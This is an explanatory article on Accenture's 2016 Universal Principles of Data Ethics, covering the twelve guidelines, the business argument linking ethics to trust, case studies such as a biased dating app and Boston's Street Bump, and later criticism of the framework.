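# Accenture's Universal Principles of Data Ethics (2016)

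## What Accenture published in 2016 and why it tied ethics to trust

The Universal Principles of Data Ethics are twelve guidelines for organisations that collect, analyse or sell data. Accenture, a global consulting and technology-services company, published them in 2016 so that businesses, public agencies and charities could use them to write their own codes of ethics. Data ethics is the study and practice of deciding what people may rightly do with data, beyond what law and security require. The guidelines belong to a larger set of papers, which argue that companies earn trust by treating data ethically and that trust brings business.

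### The people and the papers

In 2016 Accenture had about 373,000 employees and clients in more than 120 countries. Its research arm, Accenture Labs, worked from six sites, including Silicon Valley, Bangalore and Dublin. The firm's Technology Vision team, which forecasts technology trends each year, launched a Data Ethics Research Initiative that brought together Labs staff and people from more than a dozen outside organisations. *Building digital trust*, an eleven-page report from Accenture Labs, summarises the initiative's work for businesses, government agencies and non-governmental organisations.

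The lead contact was Steven Tiell, Senior Principal for Digital Ethics at the Labs. Constellation Research's short biography, *Steven Tiell*, credits him with establishing Accenture's positions on data ethics and digital trust. It says he had previously worked in systems integration at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and researched media technology in shops. IEEE's speaker profile, also titled *Steven Tiell*, says he later led Accenture's Responsible Innovation Strategy.

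The summary report names six contributors. Harrison Lynch and Richard Bartley worked for Accenture, and the other four were outsiders: Jacob Metcalf of Ethical Resolve, MJ Petroni of Causeit, Aman Ahuja of The Data Guild and Scott L. David of the University of Washington. In an article for the trade magazine Baseline, Tiell wrote that Accenture recommended the twelve guidelines with input from Metcalf, a founding partner of Ethical Resolve, which does consulting and research on ethics. Causeit published its own version of the paper on informed consent, which lists Petroni and a colleague, Jessica Long, as authors and Tiell, Lynch and David as contributors. Outsiders therefore wrote at least one of the papers that carry Accenture's name.

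The summary report draws on six papers:

| Paper | Subject |
|---|---|
| *Taxonomies for impact along the data supply chain* | A common vocabulary for ethical decisions about data |
| *Universal principles of data ethics* | The twelve guidelines for writing a code |
| *Ethical decisions throughout the data supply chain* | Questions for managers at each stage of a project |
| *Informed consent/implications of doing no harm* | Consent, and how to avoid harm as data moves from use to use |
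| *Data sharing best practices* | Ten rules for partners who exchange data |
| *Ethical algorithms for sense and respond systems* | Automated systems that collect data and act on it |

Much of the reasoning is older than these papers. In *The case for data ethics*, an undated article for Accenture's journal Outlook, Tiell began with the dilemma that competition pushes companies to gather more kinds of data, faster, while other people press them for fine-grained control over how the companies use it. He argued that complying with regulation was a starting point but not enough, since most regulation dealt only with privacy.

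Another forerunner came from a different part of the firm, the Accenture Institute for High Performance. On 13 January 2016, Accenture (2016) announced the institute's report *Guarding and Growing Personal Data Value* and warned that businesses' use of personal data was "at risk", meaning that companies could lose their supply of data. Customers had lost confidence in data security and were acting on their worries about privacy. Some wanted payment for their data, and new tools helped others avoid collection altogether. Regulators were changing the rules, and watchdogs such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the United States were examining business practice more closely.

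In response, the institute recommended five principles: stewardship (managing data as the people who provide it expect), transparency, empowerment (giving customers more control), equity (giving them a clearer and perhaps larger return for their data) and inclusion (using data to benefit society). Its evidence came partly from an online survey of 578 business professionals in seven countries, which the polling firm Kadence International ran in July and August 2015. Ninety percent rated stewardship the most important principle for their reputation and for responsible management, and 74 percent said their businesses were acting on it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that 79 percent of respondents said their companies collected data directly from individuals.

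Stewardship, transparency and inclusion all have counterparts among the twelve guidelines, but paying people for their data does not. The larger change is that the guidelines start with risks to the people the data describes, whereas the January report starts with what companies stand to lose. The summary report containing the guidelines still mostly discusses risk to the firm.

### Security, privacy and ethics

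Accenture Labs defines digital trust as a widely held belief that a brand is reliable, capable, safe, open and truthful in its digital practices. This definition describes what people believe about a company, which may be false. It also doesn't mention fairness, so a company could in principle meet it while being open about a practice that treats some people badly.

To show where trust is won or lost, Accenture Labs divides the life of data into seven steps and calls them the data supply chain:

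1. Acquire: take in data from sensors, systems or people, and record where it came from and what consent came with it, wherever possible.
2. Store: put it somewhere secure that analysts can still reach.
3. Aggregate: combine separate datasets into a larger and more useful one.
4. Analyse: examine and transform the data to find something new.
5. Use: apply the findings to a decision, a product or a service.
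6. Share or sell: give other parties access to the data or the findings.
7. Dispose: remove the data from servers so that nobody can release or use it later.

A data discloser is a person, process or system that creates data and passes it on. Others manipulate the data, and still others benefit from the result. The person who first discloses the data may know nothing about what happens to it at the fifth or sixth step.

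Along this chain, the summary report considers ethics alongside two older concerns, security and privacy. Security is about whether the organisation adequately protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its data. Privacy is about whether its controls satisfy the regulations. Ethics is about whether the organisation should collect, change or use the data in this way at all.

The difference is clearest in a case that Accenture Labs presents as a true story, without naming the company. The developers of a dating app had to get users to spend more time on it. Their analysis found a strong correlation between engagement and ethnic and racial bias. Under pressure to improve the business figures, they released a new matching algorithm that predicted and reinforced these biases. The fault lay in what the company used its own data for. Nobody broke in and no records leaked, so a security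 audit would have found nothing, and a check of the company's privacy controls might have found nothing either.

Privacy has an unusually narrow meaning in this scheme because it amounts to legal compliance. The line between privacy and ethics therefore depends on local law. The same misuse of data is a compliance failure in a country that prohibits it and an ethical failure in one that doesn't. This is awkward for a vocabulary that Accenture hoped professionals everywhere would share, but it makes clear to managers in lightly regulated markets that a lawyer's approval doesn't make a use of data ethical.

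### The business argument, step by step

Accenture argued that data creates risks that security does not cover, and that careless use of data destroys the trust that brings growth. It concluded that using data ethically is good for business.

The best supported of these claims is that data creates risks beyond security. The dating app is one example. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Achieving Trust Through Data Ethics* describes another, in which Danish researchers used scraping software to collect the personal details of nearly 70,000 users of an online dating site, then published usernames, political leanings and drug use on an open scientific forum. Many people were outraged even though the information was already public. Accenture Labs also describes a smartphone app that detected potholes from the jolts its users' phones recorded. The first cities to adopt it gave most attention to roads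 in wealthy districts, where more people owned smartphones. These cases show that such harms occur, but not how often, or how large the risk is compared with that of an ordinary data breach.

The claim that careless use destroys trust is weaker, because it leaves out a condition. People have to learn about the careless use before it can change their trust in a company. The summary report does not state whether the dating app's users discovered what the algorithm did, or whether any of them left. It reports damage to public trust in the pothole case but gives no measure of it. The examples support a narrower claim, that careless use can destroy trust once people hear of it and mind.

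To link trust to growth, the summary report gives the example of Everledger, which keeps a permanent digital ledger of diamonds and their past transactions to reduce fraud and the trade in conflict gems. Everledger knew it had to make its system transparent and auditable to attract investors. But Everledger sells a trustworthy record, so its example may not apply to a dating app or an online shop. The January report describes how Deutsche Telekom joined other email providers in a secure service that kept users' data inside Germany. Accenture reports a six-figure rise in new subscribers during Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance in 2013. Those customers had just learned that foreign agencies might be reading their mail. Their choice shows demand for protection against outsiders, which is again a matter of security, but it doesn't show much about how customers reward a company that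 limits its own use of their data.

Accenture kept making the claim. Announcing a later study of workforce data, Mark Knickrehm, then head of its strategy business, called trust a "quantifiable metric" with an effect on revenue and earnings. For that study, Accenture surveyed workers and executives and modelled how collecting data about staff affects trust between employees and employers. This does not show that customers spend more when a company handles their data well. Accenture also sells advice on these matters, so it has an interest in the answer.

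Even if trust brings growth, ethics does not necessarily pay, because it also has costs. Tiell's earlier article was more careful about this than the summary report. Tiell wrote that data ethics becomes a selling point only once a company has the controls to manage its data in fine detail and at scale. A company without those controls must pay for them first. The summary report also calls trust a "differentiator" several times, but an advantage over competitors lasts only while they lack it. Accenture Labs itself predicted that data ethics policies would become commonplace and that insurers would one day cover digital ethics as they do cyberattacks. Good conduct would then be a cost of staying in the market, which may still be worth paying, rather than an advantage over competitors.

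### What the executives' survey measured

The figures that accompany the argument come from a survey for Accenture's Technology Vision 2016. Its method appears in Accenture's *Winners in the Digital Economy Will Place People First* (2016), a press release of 26 January. Accenture Research questioned more than 3,100 business and IT executives in 11 countries and 12 industries. Most were directors or top executives. Their companies had revenues of at least $500 million a year, and the majority had more than $6 billion. The summary report prints four results in large type:

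| Result | What it records |
|---|---|
| 81 percent agree that the risks from improper handling grow "exponentially" as data becomes more valuable | Executives' expectation about risk |
| 80 percent report strong demand among knowledge workers for more ethical controls on data | Executives' impression of what their staff want |
| 83 percent agree that trust is the cornerstone of the digital economy | Assent to a general statement |
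| 94 percent of organisations must meet requirements on ethical data handling beyond their own protocols | Executives' account of their obligations |

These figures record executives' opinions, including the view that risks are growing exponentially. They don't measure those risks, or any actual harms, lost customers or profit. The 80 percent figure is second-hand, because the survey went to managers rather than the workers it describes. The survey is good evidence that leaders of very large companies were worried about data in 2016, or at least thought they should say so. It doesn't show whether they were right to worry, and it provides no evidence about small firms, charities or public agencies, for whom Accenture also meant its guidance.

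The 94 percent figure is in tension with the rest of the argument. If nearly every large organisation already had to meet outside requirements on the ethical handling of data, ethics was less of an open "frontier" in 2016 than the summary report suggests. The strength of this objection depends largely on who imposed those requirements (regulators, business partners, professional bodies), and the figure is printed without that information.

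### When misconduct pays and nobody finds out

Suppose a company could earn $10 million from a harmful use of data but would lose $50 million in business if it were caught. If the chance of being caught is one in three, the expected loss is about $17 million and the business argument favors restraint. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is $5 million and the same argument favors going ahead, even though the harm to the people in the data is the same.

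The dating app may well have been such a case. Its biased design helped raise the figure that the developers had been told to increase, and users had no obvious way to see how the app chose their matches. Harm is even harder to discover when a company cannot track its own data, because a journalist or customer has little chance of finding what the company itself cannot. Causeit observes in the paper on consent that most organisations are not yet prepared to track data well enough to discover harms to users.

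The summary report's sample questions for managers include one about what the organisation would risk "if a watchdog group knew" how it was using the data. A manager could read this as a request for a risk estimate and do the sum above, in which a low chance of discovery makes the problem smaller. But the watchdog already knows in this scenario, so a manager could also read the question as asking whether the company would be willing to defend this use in the open. The odds of discovery don't matter on that reading, and the question would have identified the problem with the dating app. The wording favours the first reading because it stresses risks to the organisation.

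In his earlier article, Tiell gives a reason for ethics that does not depend on profit. He argues that a community develops shared norms for new situations, that people who follow them are considered moral, and that those who set an example gain trust. But by community he means "the business community at large". If its norms tolerate the hidden use of data, a company can follow them all and still wrong the people whose data it holds.

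Other writers on business ethics do not make the duty to act ethically depend on profit. *Towards an ethical code for data based business* (2019) uses a well-known pyramid of corporate responsibility, in which society requires a firm to be profitable and obey the law, and also expects it to behave ethically. The same paper concedes that companies have come to care about ethics "if only for reputational reasons". Accenture appeals to this motive, which makes sense as a way to keep executives reading. But the first of its twelve guidelines makes possible harm to individuals and communities the most important consideration, whether or not the harm would be discovered or affect profit, so a manager who accepts it does not need to weigh either.

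## The guidelines on people, consent and the use of data

In paraphrase, the twelve guidelines for organisations and the people who handle their data are:

1. Put respect for the people behind the data first.
2. Take account of how a dataset may be used later on.
3. Know the history of data and tools, because it shapes the results of using them.
4. Try to give data the privacy and security that people expect for it.
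5. Obey the law, but treat it as a minimum.
6. Be wary of collecting data just to have more of it.
7. Remember that data can include people or shut them out.
8. As far as possible, tell the people who supply data how you analyse it and use it in marketing.
9. Be honest about your qualifications, keep to professional standards and hold your peers to them.
10. Aim for designs that are transparent, configurable, accountable and auditable.
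11. Put products and research through ethics review, inside the organisation and perhaps outside it.
12. Keep governance strong, make sure the whole team knows it and review it regularly.

Accenture Labs offered this list as material for a code. It chose not to write dozens of industry-specific codes, because a code needs norms that its community generally agrees on, and each organisation knows its own field best. A gym chain, for example, might turn guideline 2 into a rule that staff must ask members again before passing their workout records to any company outside fitness. It is much easier to tell when an employee has broken that rule than when they have failed to "account for" something.

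The wording also varies between publications. Slides from 2017 by Kate Carruthers, a specialist in data governance, reproduce the version in the separate paper on the guidelines. In that version, guideline 3 covers provenance, the record of where data came from and how people collected and handled it, while in the summary report it covers past uses of data and tools. The provenance wording fits the accompanying explanation better, since even an unused dataset has a history of collection and consent. In his Baseline article, Tiell shortened the text and dropped some of its hedges. "Seek to match" safeguards with expectations became "match", and the duty to "strive" to respect disclosers' intentions became a duty to respect them.

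### Harm to individuals and groups

Guideline 1 puts possible harm to individuals and communities above all other considerations wherever findings from data "could impact the human condition". Accenture Labs is particularly concerned that companies will use knowledge about a population to limit one person's possibilities unfairly. Without the word "unfairly", the guideline would rule out most credit checks, because a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant who would probably default also limits that person's possibilities. The guideline offers no test of unfairness, so each code has to specify which limits are unfair.

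The dating app broke this guideline under any interpretation, because its developers put business figures ahead of avoiding harm to users. *Dating through the Filters*, an essay on the ethics of dating apps, explains how such harm can grow. Collaborative filtering, a common recommendation method, predicts what a user will like from the choices of people who have behaved similarly. On dating apps, those choices show a preference for white men and women. The system learns this pattern and shows other users to fewer people, which gives them fewer chances to attract interest. It then uses their lack of matches as further evidence of what people want. According to the essay, such systems can make users' behaviour more alike and more biased. Accenture Labs doesn't identify the method behind the app it describes, but a feedback loop like this would fit its account.

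The developers could have replied that they gave users what users wanted, which has some force because people have a right to choose whom they date. In *Debiasing Desire*, Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018) examine how the design of dating platforms can worsen or reduce bias, and they argue that designers can change patterns of contact without overriding users' decisions. An app can let people decline anyone without using race to decide whom it shows them.

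Guideline 7 covers harm that falls unequally on groups, even when nobody intends it. Data professionals should try to reduce the unequal effects of their products and listen to the communities affected. A team would break the guideline by releasing a product without checking whom it leaves out, or by ignoring those people's complaints. The obvious example is a pothole app said to have favoured wealthy districts, though accounts of what happened conflict.

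Accenture Labs does not name a city, but its story closely resembles that of Street Bump, an app that Boston developed in 2011 and 2012. According to the City of Boston's web page *Street Bump*, the city collected the app's data on a map. In *Beware of the gaps in Big Data*, the journalist Edd Gent wrote that the system reported a disproportionate number of potholes in wealthier neighbourhoods because younger and richer residents were more likely to download the app. He added that the city reacted quickly.

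The White House's *Big Data* (2014), a government review of the technology's benefits and risks, gives a different account. The team realised before launch that poor and elderly people were less likely to carry smartphones, so it first gave the app to road inspectors, who serve all parts of the city equally, and later supplemented their data with the public's. The source was a former manager of the project, who knew the details but also had a reason to present it well. These accounts are good evidence that such an app could favour wealthy areas, but weak evidence that any city's repairs did, because none of them gives figures for repairs in rich and poor districts.

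### Later uses and earlier history

Under guideline 2, data professionals should try to use data in ways that fit what the people who disclosed it intended and understood. Accenture Labs observes that many regulations classify data by status, such as public, private or proprietary, although what a company does with the data matters more to the people concerned. For example, the dating profiles that the Danish researchers released were already public, so critics questioned the "collecting, bundling, and broadcasting" of them, as MIT Sloan Management Review reported. Someone who lets other visitors to a dating site read about their drug use has not agreed to appear in a published research dataset.

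Accenture Labs also imagines a fitness company that brings its customers' data into a partnership with an insurer. The customers had agreed to let the company use the data to tailor fitness offers, but they might have felt differently if they had known the offers would one day include insurance.

The example doesn't give enough detail to tell whether this partnership breaks the guideline. If the insurer only advertises a policy to people who exercise, some customers may be surprised but few will suffer. If it charges people more because they have stopped going to the gym, it uses the data against the people who supplied it. The summary report's sample questions for managers help to distinguish these cases. They cover whether the discloser consented to this specific use, and whether sharing or selling the data improves the discloser's experience, leaving aside the seller's own ability to operate.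 That last condition rules out the familiar defence that any sale of data benefits customers because the income keeps the service running. Managers should also ask whether disclosers expect payment.

The guideline has a gap, because the person who discloses data is not always the person the data describes. In the paper on consent, Causeit discusses a social network user who uploads a photo of someone else and tags them in it. It suggests that software could detect when the tagged person reacts badly or receives hostile messages. Moderators could then offer that person a way to remove the tag or ask for the photo to be removed. Respecting the uploader's intentions would not help the person in the photo, who has to rely on guideline 1.

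Guideline 3 starts from the claim that there is "no such thing as raw data", because people decide what to record and how, and the tools used to analyse data also reflect earlier human decisions. As far as possible, an organisation should be able to audit this history, including the context of collection, the method of consent, the chain of responsibility and any checks on quality and accuracy. A company that buys customer records and can't find out what the customers agreed to would fail this guideline, however carefully it treated the records afterwards.

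Tools need the same scrutiny. Causeit gives the example of risk scores that American courts consult when deciding bail, sentencing and probation. The news organisation ProPublica investigated the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county in 2013 and 2014. By Causeit's account, the algorithm was little better than a coin toss at identifying who would reoffend, which a judge who sees only the score has no way of knowing.

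### What people expect and what companies tell them

Under guideline 4, designers and data professionals should consider what privacy and security people expect, which varies with the context, and match their safeguards to those expectations as far as possible. Causeit shows how a ride-sharing app could fall short of them. Drivers and passengers expect the app to track them during a ride. If the consent agreement also allows tracking at other times, the company can infer passengers' interests from the places they visit, or discover that a driver also works for a competitor. This would surprise many users, even though they had agreed to it.

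A company can close such a gap by protecting the data better or by telling users to expect less, and the guideline allows both. It also gives the least protection to people who expect the least, some of whom do so because they don't know what their data reveals. Other expectations are impossible to meet, such as the assumption that nobody can identify people in a dataset without names. Accenture Labs calls anonymity "a myth" once datasets are large enough, because anyone who combines several can identify individuals fairly easily. The White House found that investment in combining data was many times greater than investment in privacy-enhancing technologies.

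Guideline 8 is about explanation, and Accenture Labs argues that openness when data is collected reduces larger risks later. Its discussion of online shopping suggests an example of a breach. Shoppers may well know that retailers use their purchase histories to choose discounts, but they are only slowly learning that the same item can cost different amounts in different places, and they can't object to a practice they don't know about. The White House described a similar practice among some physical retailers, whose algorithm set discounts by customers' presumed location. People in richer areas got larger discounts, possibly because shops in poorer areas had less competition.

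But a company can follow guideline 8 and leave its customers no better informed, because explanations don't help people who never read them. The American online advertising industry put an icon on many adverts that linked to information about tracking and a way to opt out. The icon appeared billions of times, according to the industry, yet only a tiny fraction of users understood or used it. The White House considered several reasons: the privacy tools may have been hard to find or use, people may have grown tired of privacy notices, or most may not have minded personalised adverts.

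Guideline 6 would reduce the amount of data that companies have to protect and explain. Accenture Labs reasons that data collected today will be useful in ways nobody can predict, and that collecting less may improve analysis as well as reduce risk. Companies have tended to respond to the same uncertainty by collecting more. The White House observed that the case for collecting as much as possible is strong when storage is cheap and future innovation is unpredictable. The guideline only calls for wariness and "due consideration", so a company that considers the matter and still collects everything has arguably complied. The paper on consent is stricter. It tells organisations to collect only the minimum that a specific application needs, and a company can clearly break that rule.

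### Consent when data keeps moving

Informed consent requires a person to understand what data the organisation takes, who will have it, how they will use it and what harm could follow, and then to agree. Clicking "accept" is evidence only of agreement. Causeit gives the example of Apple's iTunes licence agreement. Users scroll past it to get to their music, and its dense legal language makes it hard to judge what any change means.

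Causeit prefers the public letter that Apple wrote after the FBI went to court for help in bypassing the security of an iPhone. One of the perpetrators of a 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, had used the phone. Apple explained in plain language how its security features worked, how the software that the FBI wanted would defeat them and what risks would follow. The letter shows that a company can explain a technical matter clearly to its customers. But Apple was seeking public support rather than permission, so it had good reason to stress the risks, while a company that wants people to hand over their data has a reason to play them down.

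Understanding is also harder to achieve than it was when records stayed in one place. Causeit distinguishes data at rest, stored like papers in a filing cabinet, from data in motion, which passes continuously between systems that transform it. Social media feeds are an example of data in motion. Algorithms rearrange them as their model of the user's tastes changes, and what someone does in a connected shopping app can alter what they see. Even a failure to react to an item can reveal something that the user would rather keep private. The paper gives advice for both kinds of data at three stages:

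| Stage | Data at rest | Data in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Respect the context of the original consent, and make a real effort to renew it when combining sources | Collect the minimum, avoid identifying details where possible and preserve provenance |
| Manipulation | Work in a secure environment, and make every movement and change auditable | Encrypt data between networks, share little, anonymise as much as possible and destroy temporary combined databases |
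| Consumption | Consider how comfortable disclosers would be with the use, and get consent for each application | Do the same, encrypt the data, obey the licences of connected services and remember that nobody controls a stream after its broadcast |

Consent for each application is a demanding standard. The fitness company would have to ask its customers again before using their data for insurance products, and leave out anyone who refused or did not reply.

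Causeit argues that when users change a privacy setting, the change should apply to everything they have already shared as well as what they share later. This could partly correct the fault in a network that launched without fully informed consent. The organisation should also have a plan for removing data from the whole supply chain, including other companies' servers, if a breach or an unintended effect occurs, and designers have to prepare for this before launch. Partners need common standards for the ethical treatment of user data, alongside their existing agreements on security and performance. Even then, deletion can't undo every effect, such as a price the insurer has already set using workout records.

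### Sharing data with partners

Accenture Labs holds that strong ethical practice rules out sharing data without the consent of the people who disclosed it. This is firmer than guideline 2, under which professionals should "strive" to respect those people's intentions. Accenture Labs adds that businesses still need to share data widely and constantly, and it lists ten practices for doing so.

Some of these, such as ethics review and special attention to repurposed data, repeat the guidelines. Most of the others concern duties between organisations, which the guidelines barely mention. Partners should collaborate continuously and hold each other to account. They should develop common procedures for contracts but treat every contract and dataset as unique, and their agreements should identify the risks of sharing. Each is also accountable to the other for "interpretive resources", presumably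 the documentation needed to make sense of a dataset. Sharing as much as possible is not always advisable, and published research needs additional care, as the release of the dating profiles showed.

Under these practices, the fitness company and the insurer would hold a joint ethics review and sign a contract specifying the harm that insurance pricing could do, and the insurer would receive documents showing what the customers had agreed to. Accenture Labs also advises partners to treat trust as "a networked phenomenon". Customers who feel betrayed by the insurer may well blame the fitness company for supplying the data, so the fitness company needs to concern itself with the insurer's conduct too.

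### Conflicts that the list does not settle

Accenture Labs calls respect for the people behind the data "the highest priority" and does not rank the other eleven guidelines. This resolves some conflicts between guidelines. For example, dating app users who favoured people of a particular race arguably got the matches they intended, so the biased algorithm may have satisfied guideline 2. But it harmed other users, and avoiding that harm takes priority over guideline 2.

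The ranking is less useful when either choice could harm someone. If few phones in poor districts report potholes, the obvious remedy is to collect more data there, but guideline 6 favours collecting less. The conflict is partly a matter of wording, because a city that fills a known gap is not collecting data for its own sake. The solution the White House described avoids most of the problem, since inspectors can cover every street without tracking more residents.

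Dating apps can't avoid the problem so easily. To check whether an algorithm puts a racial group at a disadvantage, a company has to know or estimate its users' race, which is sensitive information it could leak or misuse. If the company doesn't collect this information, it protects users from that risk but can't easily tell whether it is treating them equally, as guideline 7 requires.

Consent raises another conflict, because people can only give specific consent to uses that someone has thought of. Guideline 6 is based on the idea that future uses are unpredictable, and Accenture Labs acknowledges that this calls into question whether truly informed consent is possible. The White House quoted the president's science advisers, who wrote that notice and consent is "defeated by exactly the positive benefits that big data enables". The Street Bump app is a harmless example. Residents complained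 mostly about potholes, but the City of Boston learned from the app that sunken manhole covers caused four times as many bumps. The city then worked with utility companies to fix 1,250 of the worst covers. Consent limited to finding potholes would not have covered this use of the data, though few drivers would have minded it.

Nobody can understand an agreement that asks for consent to every possible future use of their data. A company could instead ask again whenever a new use arises, as Causeit recommends when organisations combine data from several sources. It would then have to keep a way of reaching each person and a link between that person and their records. It needs the same link to let people withdraw their consent. Yet the paper also tells organisations to avoid identifying details and to anonymise shared data as much as possible. Removing every link to the people in a dataset makes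 it harder to expose them, but it also leaves them unable to refuse new uses or withdraw consent.

In its practices for data sharing, Accenture Labs advises partners to emphasise process and transparency when ethical principles or regulations are unclear. In such cases, partners who followed this advice would have to explain how they reached a decision, but they would still have to choose which harm to risk.

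## The guidelines on professionals and firms, and what critics said of them

Guidelines 5 and 9 to 12 concern the people and organisations that have to choose in such conflicts. Most of the published criticism is about this part of Accenture's work, because it relates to who has the power to stop a harmful use of data.

### Leaders, professionals and reviewers

Under Guideline 5, leaders must always obey the law and should also set stricter rules of their own, because legislation has mostly failed to keep up with digital technology. Accenture Labs warns that "compliance means complacency". Tiell changed this to "mere compliance" in his Baseline article, which is fairer to companies that obey the law and also do more. Accenture Labs doesn't suggest how much stricter the rules should be or who should enforce them, and it doesn't discuss laws that cause harm. If a government orders a company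 to hand over the private messages of its critics, the company can't both "always follow the law" and treat respect for those people as its highest priority.

Under Guideline 9, individual data scientists and other practitioners should not overstate their expertise and should hold one another to professional standards. An analyst who has only worked in advertising, for example, shouldn't claim to understand hospital data. It's unclear which standards apply, because data science had no equivalent of a medical licence. In *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society*, Metcalf, Keller and boyd found that the field had no accreditation process. Most computer scientists didn't know that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, had a code of ethics. A society can expel a member who breaks its code, but few computing jobs require membership.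 Colleagues can object to misconduct, but usually only the employer, who may have ordered it, can punish it.

Guideline 10 presumably concerns designers, but Accenture Labs doesn't define the terms transparency, configurability, accountability or auditability. In a loan app, these terms might mean that customers can see why they got an offer and stop the app from using certain data, that a named manager answers for mistakes, and that an investigator can reconstruct past decisions. But the app would arguably also comply if only the company's own staff could inspect, adjust and audit it. Accenture Labs calls data ethics "an engineering challenge", although it concedes that some ethical dilemmas have no design solution.

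Under guideline 11, organisations should put both products and research through ethics review. Metcalf and colleagues describe a dispute that shows why including both matters. In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment in which they had altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. They found that the emotional tone of the posts people saw slightly affected the tone of what they wrote. The users had agreed only to Facebook's general terms of service. Critics thought this was far too little consent for an experiment on people's emotions, while defenders replied that online services depend on such tests. Under guideline 11, the experiment would need review whether it was classed as research or as a product test, whereas American rules on research ethics generally don't cover a company's product tests.

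Accenture Labs leaves the review largely undefined, including who sits on it and whether it can stop a product. (Accenture discussed who should sit on ethics committees in a 2019 report.) The closest it comes to an answer is a comparison with code review, in which programmers check one another's work. Many software teams don't release code until a reviewer approves it, so the comparison suggests that the review could block a product, but Accenture Labs doesn't give it that power. It mentions external review only as a possibility, and it justifies an outside board by saying the board can add to public trust, which a board could do without changing any products.

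Metcalf and colleagues cite a more definite proposal from the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who suggested "Consumer Subject Review Boards" that would give users of online services some say over their data. They say companies often hold an ethics review shortly before launch, when the product is already developed and expensive to cancel. Because companies now alter data products continuously, Metcalf and colleagues want ethical assessment to continue throughout a product's life. They warn that voluntary review could be hard to enforce if nothing happens to those who ignore it.

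Guideline 12 also applies to organisations, which need to keep reviewing their data governance because regulation, technology and public attitudes keep changing. Accenture Labs wants this governance to be transparent but doesn't specify whether the public or only staff should be able to see it. It also sets no timetable and puts nobody in charge.

### Questions for each step of the supply chain

To turn a code into daily practice, Accenture Labs offers managers sample questions for each step of the data supply chain. It divides them into external concerns, mostly about what people outside the organisation know and expect, and internal concerns, mostly about the organisation's own conduct. In paraphrase, they are:

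| Step | External concerns | Internal concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire and store | Do people know that they disclosed the data, and how? Can they inspect it? Do they know how the company means to use it? | Do the collection methods follow best practice? Did people give informed consent? How secure is the storage? |
| Aggregate and analyse | What kinds of harm could someone malicious do with all the combined data? | What biases crept in while staff handled the data? Did anyone perform an ethics review? |
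| Use | Did people consent to this specific use, and was the agreement clear about it? | Does the use fit their intentions? What would the organisation risk if a watchdog knew? |
| Share or sell | Do people expect control, ownership, payment or transparency? Did they give informed consent? | Does sharing improve their experience? Is there a more transparent way to do it? |
| Dispose | Do people know how long the company keeps their data? Would they be surprised that it still exists? | Should the company notify them? Do any metadata or backup copies remain? |

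The table partly settles when ethics review should happen, placing it before the company uses its findings. But managers only have to ask whether a review took place, not what the reviewers concluded or whether anyone listened to them.

### A retailer that sets prices by location

Accenture Labs doesn't apply these questions to its own example of online prices that vary by location. Suppose a retailer sells a coat for $60 in districts with competing shops and for $70 where people have few alternatives. The retailer estimates each visitor's location from their internet connection and combines this with their past purchases and a map of competing shops.

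The questions on acquiring data raise the problem that many customers don't know a website can work out roughly where they are before they type anything, even a delivery address. Hardly any will know that their location affects the price. When the retailer combines its data, it also creates a file from which a thief could learn where customers live, what they have bought and how much they are willing to pay.

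The question about bias is less useful. If the retailer's analysis is accurate, people in some districts do have less choice, and the analysts can truthfully answer that they introduced no bias. Those people may also be poorer, as with the location-based discounts that the White House described. Guideline 7 covers this harm, but none of the sample questions is directly about who pays more.

At the next step, the retailer has to admit that customers gave their addresses for delivery and didn't consent to the retailer using them to set prices. The watchdog question is also uncomfortable, because a journalist could expose the retailer by looking up the same coat from two districts. If the retailer sold its estimates of what each district will pay, the sale would benefit other shops but not customers. Even if it later deleted every address, it could keep the $70 price and everything it had learned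 from the addresses.

These answers give a conscientious manager plenty of reasons to change the plan. The retailer could charge everyone the same, or vary the price only where delivery costs more, which is easy to explain to customers. But it could also add a sentence about location to its terms of service, count that as consent and keep the $70 price. Accenture Labs doesn't specify which answers should stop a project. It doesn't oppose pricing by location, and thinks "careful deployment" can improve marketing.

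### Roots in research ethics

Much of the guidelines' vocabulary, including harm, consent and review, comes from the ethics of medical and behavioural research. A likely source is Jacob Metcalf, whose input Tiell acknowledged. Stanford HAI's biography, *Jacob Metcalf*, describes him as a researcher at Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology. He studies there how data ethics develops in places with no tradition of research ethics, such as industry.

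Before the guidelines appeared, Metcalf had worked on the history of such codes. The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society's *Ethics Codes* names no author, but Stephen Downes, in a survey of professional codes, attributes it to Metcalf and dates it to 2014. It begins with the trials of Nazi doctors at Nuremberg, where defence lawyers argued that no recognised standards had prohibited their clients' experiments. The judges still convicted the doctors, but saw enough merit in the argument to set out a ten-point code for research on people.

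After further scandals in the United States, a government panel produced the Belmont Report of 1979, which is based on respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. American institutions that receive federal research money must have a board review most studies on people, or they lose the money.

Several of the guidelines have clear counterparts in this tradition. Guideline 1 combines respect for persons with the avoidance of harm, guideline 7 is about justice, and guideline 11 is about review. The guidelines also echo the paper by Metcalf and colleagues, who refer to the "power and peril" of big data, reject the idea of raw data and hold that how a dataset is used matters more than whether it is public. Guideline 1 is broader than the American rules in one respect, because it covers harm to communities, whereas university boards may consider only harm to individuals.

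But the guidelines include nothing like the threat of losing money. A company could create such a threat by refusing to fund a project until it passes review, and Accenture Labs could have recommended this.

Two warnings from the history of codes also apply to Accenture's list. One is that universal principles can be "a problematic discourse", because people write codes in response to particular abuses and the rules can become detached from the abuses that made them urgent. Downes, who is more sceptical, quotes Metcalf's summary of the principles common to many codes as typical of a presumption that ethical values are universal, when the codes of different professions vary widely. Accenture called its guidelines universal but left each community to supply its own norms, which concedes much of this criticism.

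The other warning is that codes usually put duties on individuals. The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society observed that this can protect institutions, because it moves responsibility and punishment downwards. Critics later made the same complaint about Accenture.

### Individual duties and the business model

Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, examined how technology firms talk about ethics and what they use it for. Between 2014 and 2019 they observed and interviewed people at firms including mobile network operators and data analytics consultancies, and they attended public debates on data and AI. They ended the research with eight or nine interviews (the paper gives both figures) with campaigners, corporate staff and others, all based or working in Europe. The research is good evidence of how people in the field saw corporate ethics, but the only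 source they cite on Accenture is the firm's paper on the guidelines.

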